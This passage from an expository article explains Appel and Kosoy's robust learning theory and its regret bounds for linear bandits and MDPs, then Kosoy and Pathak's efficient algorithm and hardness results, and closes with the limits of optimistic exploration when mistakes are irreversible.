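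Their algorithm forecasts the outcome of each action, then chooses a mixture of actions that should either earn a high reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. The forecasts come from a simulated betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. A forecast that falls inside a hypothesis's set counts as correct for that hypothesis. If forecasts keep falling outside the set of a true hypothesis, its bettor makes money on average, which can't go on for long because the market has a fixed amount of money. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true one is at most about 12 with 99% confidence, no matter how many rounds there are. The proof relies on the hypothesis being true, since only then is its bettor guaranteed a profit.

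They apply the theory to two kinds of problem:

- In a robust linear bandit, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. Regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, and in proportion to the dimension of the space of hypotheses. Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of that dimension.
- In a robust Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, regret is at most about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

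When regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, but this can take a long time. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the second bound falls below the largest possible shortfall only after about 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In Appel and Kosoy's second result, the designers supply only the lists of states and actions and a reward on a known scale. They don't need to supply a simulator or a radius. The class then contains every possible collection of sets, including the one that allows anything, so some hypothesis is always true. If the states don't record whether the floor is wet, the true sets have to be wide enough for both wet and dry floors, and the guaranteed value is lower.

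That works only when the designers can list every state. For larger problems, they have to choose a narrower class of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot that models its own movements precisely and people only loosely. These partial claims should be easier to get right than a full model of human behaviour. But each claim has to hold even on unusual occasions, and designers can't use the theory to work out which claims are safe to make.

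### Can a computer run these algorithms?

Appel and Kosoy do not consider computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a version of the linear bandit, with regret that still grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Actions and outcomes are points in balls, such as the inside of a sphere, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The algorithm keeps an estimate of which combinations of action and outcome are possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, with a penalty that protects against outcomes outside the estimate without ruling them out, and picks the action with the highest score.

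Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list) or letting the actions form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that action is easy but learning is still hard. The results are very new, and AI models drafted the appendix proofs under the pair's direction, so independent checking would be valuable.

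Even with a fast algorithm, this kind of learning would be unsafe where mistakes are permanent. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is optimistic about what it doesn't know, so it tries an action whose guaranteed value might be high and learns from the result. If the corridor has an open shaft that destroys the robot on its first trip, every later delivery fails. No hypothesis under which deliveries are guaranteed to succeed every day is then true, so the regret bound still holds but guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably avoid the corridor or leave the first trip to its mentor, but its performance guarantee applies only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor.
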